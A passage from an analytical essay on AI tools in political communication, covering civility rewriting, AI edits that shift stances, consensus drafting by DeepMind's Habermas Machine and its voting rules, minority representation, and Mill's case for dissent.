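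Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a different standard for acceptable influence, that an assistant should affect a user's views roughly as taking part in a deliberative poll would. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens before and after a structured discussion of policy questions. This is a better target than the midpoint, because citizens who hear the evidence may end up well to one side. But the standard depends on where users end up, so a chatbot that secretly steered everyone to such a poll's conclusions could meet it, even though its users would have had no chance to question the other citizens or change the result.

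## Rewriting political messages with AI

An AI assistant can suggest a calmer version of a message before someone sends it to a person they disagree with. This can affect the conversation between them, whereas a chatbot that argues with its user directly affects only that user's views. Rewording messages could reduce hostility without anyone giving up a position, provided that the calmer version still says what the writer meant.

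### How rewriting works

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tool that later work usually builds on. Before a user sends a message to an opponent, a language model proposes three alternatives to the draft. One restates the opponent's point to show that the user has understood it. Another acknowledges that the opponent's view is legitimate without agreeing with it. The third makes the draft more polite. The user can send any of these, with or without edits, or send the original.

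Suppose a town is about to vote on a clean-air rule for a local plant, and the organizer of the campaign against it has written that the rule would cost jobs. A resident drafts this reply: "My son carries an inhaler because of that plant, and its owners gave your campaign $40,000. You don't care who gets sick." An assistant might offer her these versions:

| Type | Suggested message | Keeps | Loses |
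|---|---|---|---|
| Restate | "You're saying the rule would cost people their jobs. Have I understood you?" | The subject | Her son, the donation, her own position and her anger |
| Validate | "I can see you care about the people who work there. I support the rule because my son carries an inhaler." | Her position and her son | The donation, the blame on the plant and her anger |
| Polite | "I believe the plant is why my son carries an inhaler, and it worries me that its owners gave your campaign $40,000." | Her son, the blame and the donation | Her certainty, her anger and the charge that he doesn't care |

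The accusation that he doesn't care is a guess about his motives, so the conversation may be better without it. But the donation is a fact he ought to answer for, and two of the three versions leave it out. A rewrite can lose much less when the draft is only an insult. In an example from Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a supporter of gun control writes "You are incredibly naive", and the polite alternative suggests that the other person may not have considered something.

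### The gun-policy experiment

In October 2022, Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In randomly selected pairs, GPT-3 suggested rewordings to one person at every other turn, even when the draft was already civil. Users accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time. About 40 percent of the accepted suggestions made the message more polite, and the rest were evenly split between restating the other person's point and validating it.

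Most of the benefit went to the user's conversation partner. When a user received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents and let them argue their case. In conversations long enough for four suggestions, the effect on reciprocity was about 6 points. The extra suggestions may not explain the larger effect, because only 44 percent of participants were in conversations that long, and people who keep talking to an opponent may respond more to courtesy.

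The users themselves didn't rate the conversation more highly, but their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount. Views on gun policy changed no more than in conversations without the tool. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

The experiment is good evidence that rewording messages can briefly make opponents more respectful without changing issue polarization. It is weaker evidence that the messages kept their meaning. The researchers checked that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the drafts, such as background checks and school safety. But messages on the same topic can differ in meaning, as "we need background checks now" and "background checks may be worth discussing" do.

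Features other than tone can also improve a political argument. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked 3,303 people in Britain and the United States to defend a position on an issue they cared about. A language model then wrote a counterargument, and the researchers varied its features at random. A respectful tone made a high-quality reply 9 percentage points more likely. Using evidence instead of emotional appeals added 6 points, and showing willingness to compromise added 5. As in the gun-policy experiment, people's attitudes didn't change.

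In an exploratory analysis, evidence and willingness to compromise helped about as much when the counterargument was rude as when it wasn't. An assistant could therefore help an angry writer find better evidence without toning down the anger.

### Whether the meaning survives

People more often ask an assistant to improve their writing in general than to make it more civil. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how general help of this kind affects political messages. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, working from the person's numerical rating, their notes or their full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.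 About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem less angry (by 3.7 points) and friendlier (by 4.5), but also more extreme (by 4.5) and more confident (by 7.8). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit. If people judge the other side by such messages, perceived polarization could rise even as hostility falls.

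AI editing can also push different people's messages in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models generally shifted posts toward one side of an issue, for example in favour of feminism and gun control and against atheism. This happened even among rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, the ones users would be likely to accept.

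A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it will edit. The models gave favourable answers when the researchers asked them directly about atheism, but tended to shift posts against it when editing.

Small shifts could build up as people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they read from others. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post and replaces an opinion x with

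m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position the AI pulls toward and m is the weight left on the writer's own opinion. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of one round of edits multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4 and the AI pulls posts toward 0.7. Each edited post gives 90 percent weight to the user's own opinion (m = 0.9) and the rest to the AI's target. Users give 20 percent weight to their starting opinion (λ = 0.2) and the rest to the posts they read. One round of edits moves the average post by 0.03, but the average opinion eventually rises by about 0.086, nearly three times as much. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60 percent of users had AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of one round. These results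 rely on assumed user opinions and an assumed averaging rule, so they show how a small bias could grow. We don't know whether this has happened.

Röttger and colleagues told a model to preserve the writer's position, but this didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. When they instead generated several versions and had a separate model, trained on readers' ratings, pick the one closest to the writer's stance, the exaggeration fell by about 55 percent. But writers then preferred the AI text to their own in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, apparently because the more faithful versions sounded less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to like its writing assistant would therefore have a reason not to reduce the exaggeration.

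### Authenticity and trust

Writers often feel that text written with AI help is less their own. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered posts sceptical of vaccines. Compared with people who wrote alone, those who had AI help thought their replies were more effective but less authentic. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* reports a smaller experiment, with 50 people, in which those who used AI to help write an essay said the result wasn't in their voice.

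On the other hand, the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's just to save effort. People may feel that a text expresses their opinion well without recognising it as theirs.

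Readers who didn't know that AI had been used placed more trust in the writers who had used it. In a game with real money, Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence and let them send any part of it to a paragraph's writer. The researchers tripled whatever readers sent, and the writer could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI than to those who hadn't. The difference was 2.49 pence when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across and 0.58 pence when it had barely changed it. Some of this trust may therefore rest on a false impression of the writer.

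The effect of telling readers that AI helped write a message is less clear. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about policies shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and that labelling them as AI-generated made no significant difference. Readers can judge an argument for a policy on its merits, whoever wrote it. But when a neighbour writes "I can see you care about the people who work there", the sentence matters mainly as a sign of what the neighbour thinks, so learning that software suggested it could weaken its effect more.

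### Anger as information

In the clean-air example, the resident is angry because her son is ill, and the organizer has less to be angry about. If both have to be civil, she has to hold back more than he does. For this reason, critics object that civility rules are hardest on people with a grievance. Readers can also learn from anger how badly something has hurt the writer, and sometimes that calmer complaints have failed. Whether or not confrontation wins political fights, a council that receives forty courteous notes about air quality may not realise that forty families are desperate.

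Argyle and colleagues recognise the danger of overemphasising civility, so they defined a good conversation as one in which people feel respected and understood. But in their experiment it was the user's partner who felt better understood. If only the resident uses the tool, the organizer may feel better heard, but the resident may not.

People can respond less warmly to a message when AI removes its emotion. In one study in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read social media posts about personal emotional experiences, either as originally written or after a long chain of retellings by AI models. For the most emotional posts, the average rating of how genuine they seemed fell from 6.02 to 4.74. Readers of the retold posts also felt less connected to the author and less moved to offer support. This is an extreme case, and a single rewrite would presumably do much less damage.

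The objection doesn't justify every angry message, because people also get angry about harms that never happened. A writer can also express anger without an insult. The resident could write, "I'm furious. My son carries an inhaler because of that plant, and its owners gave your campaign $40,000." This version drops only the guess about the organizer's motives. Developers could offer a version like it alongside the three that Argyle and colleagues tested.

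Assistants could also reduce the burden on people with a grievance by leaving their messages unchanged and helping both sides prepare in private. *Bridging the Divide* (Willis, Meacham and Tarle, 2026) argues that people can use language models to rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without risking their reputation or a friendship. Marginalised people often do most of the explaining in such disagreements, and a model could take over some of that work. For example, the organizer could ask an assistant how pollution affects children with asthma before he asks the resident to explain it.

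Willis and colleagues also consider deep disagreements, in which people reason from different frameworks. In these cases, a model could point out that the two sides are using different standards, so that neither mistakes the difference for stupidity or bad faith. They don't regard conversations with a model as a substitute for democratic dialogue. A published reply, *Bridging Divides and Building Resilience*, asks whether people could be persuaded to rehearse at all, and whether what they practise would carry over to a real argument. It also points out that practice doesn't remove the professional and social consequences of speaking up. An employee of the plant could still lose her job for voicing her criticism, however well she had rehearsed it.

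### When the sender keeps control

The usual reply to the civility objection is that nobody has to accept a suggestion. The resident can still send her angry draft, and participants in the gun-policy experiment rejected about a third of the suggestions. It would also be patronising to deny people a tool because they might choose a gentler message than a critic would like.

This reply is strongest when someone asks for help, sees the original beside the alternatives and can send either with one click. Even then, control doesn't guarantee that the message matches what the sender meant. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23 percent of the time. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up, warning writers that it tends to do so didn't make them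 edit more or choose their own text more often. Writers in the study were addressing strangers about proposals the researchers had assigned, so they might take more care with a message that mattered to them.

Default settings further weaken the sender's control. If an app fills the message box with the polite version and hides the original behind a menu, many people will send the polite version. Angry messages would then become rarer, so although the resident would still be free to send her unedited message, it could look worse beside everyone else's softened ones.

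The reply fails altogether when rewriting is automatic. If a platform softens every message as it goes out, the sender hasn't chosen the wording and may not know it changed. The platform then decides what counts as hostile, and could remove the accusation about the $40,000 as an attack.

Rewriting on the reader's side also takes the choice away from the sender. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a browser extension that looks for manipulative wording in posts and news and can replace it with a neutral version. Normally, the reader requests each rewrite, sees a mark where the text has changed and can restore the original. In an automatic mode, the extension covers new posts until it has rewritten or hidden any manipulative wording it finds, so the reader doesn't see the original first.

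Readers have a right to decide what they read, and someone who receives constant abuse has a good reason to use such a filter. But suppose the organizer's filter rewrites the resident's insulting message as "I'm concerned about air quality near the plant." He replies that he is concerned too. She doesn't know about the filter, so she concludes that he read about her son and the donation and ignored both, which gives her a new reason to dislike him.

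A neutral version may not seem equally neutral to everyone. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested news headlines in which AI had replaced charged words with milder ones. The effect on how biased and trustworthy the headlines seemed varied with the reader's political group.

The people who write a reader-side tool's instructions can also bias it. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, adding context without changing the posts. They ran its published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the post's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced this difference to one guideline, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither the posts' writers nor the readers who asked for explanations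 had chosen that guideline.

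## AI-drafted consensus statements

Consensus drafting has to produce one statement for a whole group, so unlike a tool that rewrites one person's message to another, it deals with people's positions as well as their tone. The best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

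### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. A group usually has five members, who never talk with one another. They consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spend about 15 minutes on these steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
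2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several finalists.
5. The members rank the finalists themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
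7. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank those.
8. The members choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

Most of this election is simulated, since the members see only the few drafts left after step 4. If the prediction model gets someone's opinion wrong, perhaps because they write in an unusual dialect, that person loses part of their vote without knowing it.

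The system combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other candidate head-to-head wins. If there is no such candidate, the method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its victories. Suppose nine people vote, and A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 votes C has against A, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, and therefore wins, because its 7 votes against B exceed the strength of the chain from B through C to A, which is 5.

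DeepMind chose this method because it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. Sixteen drafts from one model are likely to include several that say almost the same thing. If each member could vote only for a favourite, supporters of a popular position might split their votes among five versions of it, letting a less popular statement win.

### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The AI also took seconds rather than minutes, and Tessler and colleagues consider this speed more important than its narrow win.

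A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the amateur mediators' statements. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have been mostly in the writing. Professional mediators might have done better.

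Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Members ranked the revisions that used their critiques above those that didn't.

The process also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, roughly what would happen if one person in a group of five joined the larger side in every fifth discussion. Scores didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions, so seeing the other side's views can't explain the result. But groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the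 AI's, which suggests the cause may be this kind of mediation rather than anything special about AI.

This is a fall in issue polarization within small groups, but the measure records only which side people are on, so the score would rise by the same amount whether a dissenter had learned something or given in. The majority side also grew more often than the minority side, in 29 to 32 percent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 percent.

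To measure the minority's influence on the drafts, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in those revised after critiques. The likely reason for the increase is that the original statement appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revision moved toward the minority's view. This is good evidence that the system doesn't ignore dissenters, but it shows only which way a statement leans. A draft could mention "concerns on both sides" and land in the right place on the line without giving any of the minority's reasons.

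Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited a more representative group of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They discussed nine issues over three weekly sessions in 2023. Groups again became less divided, by a similar amount.

On some issues, most groups moved in the same direction. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. At an event described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said that views on deeply entrenched issues had largely stayed the same.

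The shift on asylum can't have been a drift toward the more common view, because most participants started on the other side or undecided. It could have come from good arguments or from a slant in the AI. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further when the drafts leaned more to one side, though their test could have missed a weak influence. The participants heard no experts and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief could receive a well-written statement that repeats it.

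### How the voting rule affects the result

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier DeepMind system, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested on similar groups. It also drafted 16 candidates and predicted how each member would react. But it predicted how strongly each member would agree and combined those scores directly, using the formula

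group score = (average of u^(1−a))^(1÷(1−a))

where u is a member's predicted agreement and a is a number the designers choose. If a is 0, the group score is the ordinary average. A higher a gives more weight to the least satisfied members, and if a is infinitely large, only the lowest score counts. If a is exactly 1, the formula doesn't work, and the designers multiply the members' scores together instead.

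Suppose the town committee that wants to close a street to cars has five members, and the AI offers them three statements. X is "Close the street to all cars now." Y is "Close it from 10 to 4, and keep a place to drop off patients at the clinic." Z is "The street should be safe and pleasant for everyone." The fifth member rates Y a little below Z because, under Y, she could drop her father off at the clinic during the closure but couldn't park there and go in with him.

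| Statement | Ratings out of 7 | Total | Lowest | Product | Head-to-head votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (bold majority view) | 7, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 26 | 1 | 1,512 | Beats Y and Z, both 4–1 |
| Y (concrete compromise) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 24 | 4 | 2,500 | Loses to X 4–1 and to Z 1–0 |
| Z (vague) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 3,125 | Loses to X 4–1, beats Y 1–0 |

X has the highest total, while Z has both the highest minimum and the highest product. X also wins under ranked voting, including the Schulze method, because it wins both of its head-to-head votes. The concrete compromise doesn't win under any of these methods.

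Nobody rates Y above Z, and one member rates it below, so any voting rule that respects the members' ratings will put Z ahead. But if Z had been removed before the vote for not saying what to do with the street, Y would have won under both the rule that picks the highest minimum rating and the rule that picks the highest product of ratings. Developers who want useful compromises may gain more from screening out empty statements than from changing the voting rule. They should be especially careful if they design drafts to suit the least satisfied member, as *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes, because that aim favours Z.

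In practice, the rules may choose different statements less often. Bakker and colleagues compared several values of a and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. Choosing statements for their high average had already raised the lowest rating compared with simpler methods. The participants were also fairly similar and agreed on about half of the questions before they began, so a case like X had few chances to arise.

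Rankings lose information that ratings contain. The fifth member's ranking shows that she puts X last, but not that she rates it 1. Comparisons between two options have the same problem, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying the scores favours the first answer. If people only say which answer they prefer, a developer can't tell which one a more egalitarian rule would choose. With ratings, however, people can exaggerate a dislike to gain influence.

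Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian". The minority's weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it guarantees the minority nothing in any particular group. They propose that the winning statement should always come from the "proportional veto core", the set of statements that no members can jointly block. Members can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and the fewer they are, the larger that share must be. For example, 30 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it.

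The fifth committee member is 20 percent of the group, so to block X alone she would have to prefer more than 80 percent of the statements to it. She prefers two of the three, or 67 percent, so she can't. Two members with her preferences could block X, because together they would need more than 60 percent. She could also block it alone if she preferred enough statements from a larger set, such as 13 out of 16.

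The veto core gives the most protection against extreme statements. Chooi and colleagues imagine an AI that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them almost as a single candidate, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, any minority larger than 1 percent could block the insult. But this protection depends on what the AI tends to write. If a model produced mostly insults, the same minority would have few alternatives it preferred, so whoever trains the model influences which groups can block which statements. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto core standard. Nobody has shown how often this happens with real groups.

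Bridging, another way to choose, favours statements that have support in every camp. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used two versions of it with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. The simpler version ranks a statement by its support in whichever camp likes it least. The other is the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature that adds users' explanations to posts on X (formerly Twitter). It estimates how much of a statement's support comes from people who share its slant, and ranks the statement by the support that remains. GPT-4 then turned the best-ranked statements into joint ones, and at least 84 percent of the participants on every side supported each one. Unlike the Schulze method, bridging would reject statement X if the fifth member belonged to a camp of her own, because X would have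 no support there. But it protects only the camps that the designers or the algorithm identify, whereas the veto core protects any set of people who share an objection. Bridging would also choose statement Z, which has support in every camp.

All of these rules give each person or camp a say without accounting for how much the decision affects them. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Four committee members might lose a pleasant walk if the street stays open, while the fifth member's father might lose access to a doctor if it closes. Such differences are hard to build into a formula because someone has to judge whose stakes are higher, and everyone has a reason to say theirs are. The critique step at least lets the fifth member explain what she would lose.

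### Whether endorsement rewards vagueness

Bakker and colleagues published a randomly chosen example from a divisive question, whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted lower ones in built-up areas. A third thought the limits were mostly right. The AI drafted a statement that the current limits were "appropriate" and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast.

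Two of the three people had wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement omits this. Stricter enforcement is a real proposal, so the statement isn't entirely vague, but it replaces the disputed proposal with others that are easier to accept and turns an argument for changing the law into a topic for public education. A statement can therefore include something from everyone and still leave out what they were arguing about, though one example from a 2022 model can't show how common this is.

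People can rate a consensus statement fairly highly even when the AI drafted it without using their opinions, so high endorsement doesn't show that the AI drew on everyone's views. In some of their tests, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two group members' opinions when the AI drafted a statement. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, which is evidence that the system uses people's opinions, but the difference was only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

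One good reply is that the outside panel rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more informative than the human mediators', so AI drafts aren't unusually empty by that standard. Another, from Tessler and colleagues, is that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. Members may endorse it as a fair account of what they agree on and what they still dispute.

The second reply works only if the statement describes the dispute. "We agree that the street is dangerous, but four of us want to close it and one needs to reach the clinic by car" would help a council, and everyone on the committee could sign it. They could all sign Z too, but it wouldn't help the council. Developers could test a statement by asking people outside the group to read it and say what the group's members want done. If the readers can't answer, or give conflicting answers, the members probably agree only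 on the wording.

### Whether computed agreement is real agreement

Some critics would object even to a precise statement that everybody endorsed. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce, and that language models should not automate them. Even an exact prediction of what five people would have agreed on after a day of argument would not be a substitute for their arguing. They also argue that people who disagree deeply and hold unequal power need fair and transparent procedures for settling their conflicts, and that a model should not replace those procedures. They would rather use language models outside formal decisions, where citizens look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

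Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. In his view this isn't deliberation, because people come to understand one another's values through friction with each other. He also notes that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants gained respect, trust or empathy for each other. Their results therefore don't show whether the process reduced affective polarization. He worries, too, that people who see AI as neutral may examine its drafts less carefully.

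Habermas's own theory may support the critics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal people should steer a deliberation toward. On this reading, a system named after Habermas that searches for the most acceptable statement is based on a misunderstanding of his theory.

Tessler has conceded part of this. According to the GovLab's account, he called the method "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with traditional discussion. Members do exchange some reasons, because they criticise a draft and the AI revises it in response. Writing privately also prevents the loudest person from dominating, as often happens in meetings. But members can't reply to each other. The fifth committee member can write that her father needs the clinic, and the AI can add a drop-off point to the draft, but the others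 can't ask her whether that would be enough.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what people do with the statement. If the committee reads the draft at the start of a meeting, argues about it and then votes, the AI has saved some time and the members still make the decision. If the council adopts the draft because an algorithm reports 80 percent endorsement, the objection applies in full. The peacebuilders' project was closer to the first case. Participants discussed the results within their own communities before a joint dialogue among all the groups. Human experts reviewed the AI's wording, and the participants voted on the final statements.

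The anthropologist Janet Connor makes a different criticism of Polis, an online platform that governments and civic groups use to find agreement among large numbers of people. Participants submit comments of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's comments, but they can't reply. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the comments with the most support in every group. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that the platform's developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes, rather than something people achieve by talking. She expects that adding language models would produce generic, widely acceptable statements and "illusions of consensus".

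Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one experiment. The software had reported a consensus, but he could see no substantive connection between the comments in it. Most people in a town might, for instance, agree with "Repair the roads", "Lower the local tax" and "Don't borrow money" even if the town can't do all three, so their agreement on each comment would not mean they had agreed on a plan.

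Connor's evidence comes mainly from developers' public statements and media coverage, so it is better evidence of how developers think about consensus than of what usually happens on the platform. Her criticism also fits some systems better than others. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments read and judged a whole statement, so nobody had to infer their agreement from votes on separate comments. Polis shows where groups differ as well as where they agree. *Habermolt* (2026) describes it as a way to map disagreement, in contrast to the Habermas Machine's single statement. Organisers give a more honest picture when they publish the whole map rather than only the comments everyone liked.

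### Whether AI drafts drop minority views

The Habermas Machine has been fair to minorities on average, but the evidence comes only from groups of about five. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could handle hundreds of people at once. A short statement has room for only a few points, so it could more easily leave out the views of ten dissenters among 1,000 people than those of one dissenter in a group of five.

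*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models at this larger scale. The models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. The researchers trained a smaller model on people's ratings of other summaries, then used it to score how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores than everyone else, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual reasoning, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For most models, these opinions also scored lower, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked people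 at random instead, the gap nearly disappeared, so group size can't explain the lower scores.

Very few people both felt they were in a minority and had unusual reasoning. Those who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them with less certainty, while those with unusual reasoning mostly didn't realise it was unusual. A developer who fixed one problem could therefore miss the other. For example, asking participants whether they feel unheard wouldn't find the person with the rare argument about tariffs, even though rare arguments may be the ones a group most needs to hear if it is to avoid a mistake.

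These results are less certain than the Habermas Machine's in one respect, because the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges. The summaries were also written in a single attempt, with no step for people to read and criticise a draft. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority gained influence only after that step. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the summary results to argue that developers should judge these systems by the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. That seems right, since users who are satisfied with a summary may not know what it left out.

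A critique round for 1,000 people would be harder to run, because each person would have to read the draft and notice that it had dropped their point. Lazar and Manuali describe another option, called generative social choice, in which an AI writes a short list of statements instead of a single one, and any large enough group of people with similar views is entitled to a statement that represents them. In a test on abortion policy, 84 percent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Such a list would preserve disagreement that a single statement might hide, though it wouldn't tell a legislature what to do about abortion. It would still leave out very small minorities, unless the organisers also let people attach a dissent.

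## How disagreement helps a group correct its errors

The unusual arguments that AI drafts tend to leave out may well be wrong, so a group might seem to lose little by dropping them. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons to think otherwise. Each rests on a premise about error:

1. The group may be wrong. Nobody is infallible, so people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false may be silencing the truth.
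2. The group may be partly wrong. Popular opinions seldom contain the whole truth, and a mistaken opinion may supply some of what is missing.
3. People who are right may not know why. If nobody challenges their opinion, they hold it as a prejudice and can't answer a good objection when one comes.
4. People who are right may forget what their opinion means. Without debate they go on repeating the words, which no longer affect what they do.

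Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them, not just a summary, because a teacher who presents an opinion in order to refute it seldom does it justice. The chatbots that Lira Luttges and colleagues built to represent each party exaggerated that party's views, which suggests that his worry also applies to AI.

Mill also anticipated the objection that an opinion can do harm whether or not it is true. A developer might say, for instance, that an assistant should discourage a divisive view to keep social peace. Mill answered that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, so someone who suppresses a view as harmful can be just as mistaken as someone who suppresses it as false.

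These arguments show that disagreement can help a group, but not how often it does. Dissenters can be wrong too, so a group that listens to them will pick up some falsehoods along with the truths. Later researchers have used mathematical models to work out when disagreement is likely to help more.

### When errors cancel out

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, explain why crowds can guess well with an identity from the social scientist Scott Page. If a group uses the average of its members' guesses, then

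squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of the guesses

Suppose four council members estimate how many parking spaces a new library needs, and the right number is 50. They guess 30, 40, 70 and 80. Their average guess is 55, so the group's squared error is 25. The members' squared errors are 400, 100, 400 and 900, which average 450, and the variance of their guesses is 425. The group does much better than its typical member because the low guesses offset the high ones.

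Now suppose all four consult an assistant that says 60, and each moves halfway toward that number. The table compares this case with one where the assistant gives the right answer.

| | Guesses | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30, 40, 70, 80 | 450 | 425 | 25 |
| Assistant says 60 | 45, 50, 65, 70 | 162.5 | 106.25 | 56.25 |
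| Assistant says 50 | 40, 45, 60, 65 | 112.5 | 106.25 | 6.25 |

The assistant that says 60 makes the members more accurate on average but makes the group less accurate. The assistant that says 50 improves both. When members move halfway toward the assistant's answer, it helps the group if it is closer to the truth than the group's average was. It also helps if it errs in the opposite direction by less than three times as much, because the two errors then partly cancel. In this example, any answer between 35 and 55 helps the group. But any answer between about 8 and 82 would reduce the members' average error, so some very poor advice would pass an experiment that measured only whether individual users became more accurate.

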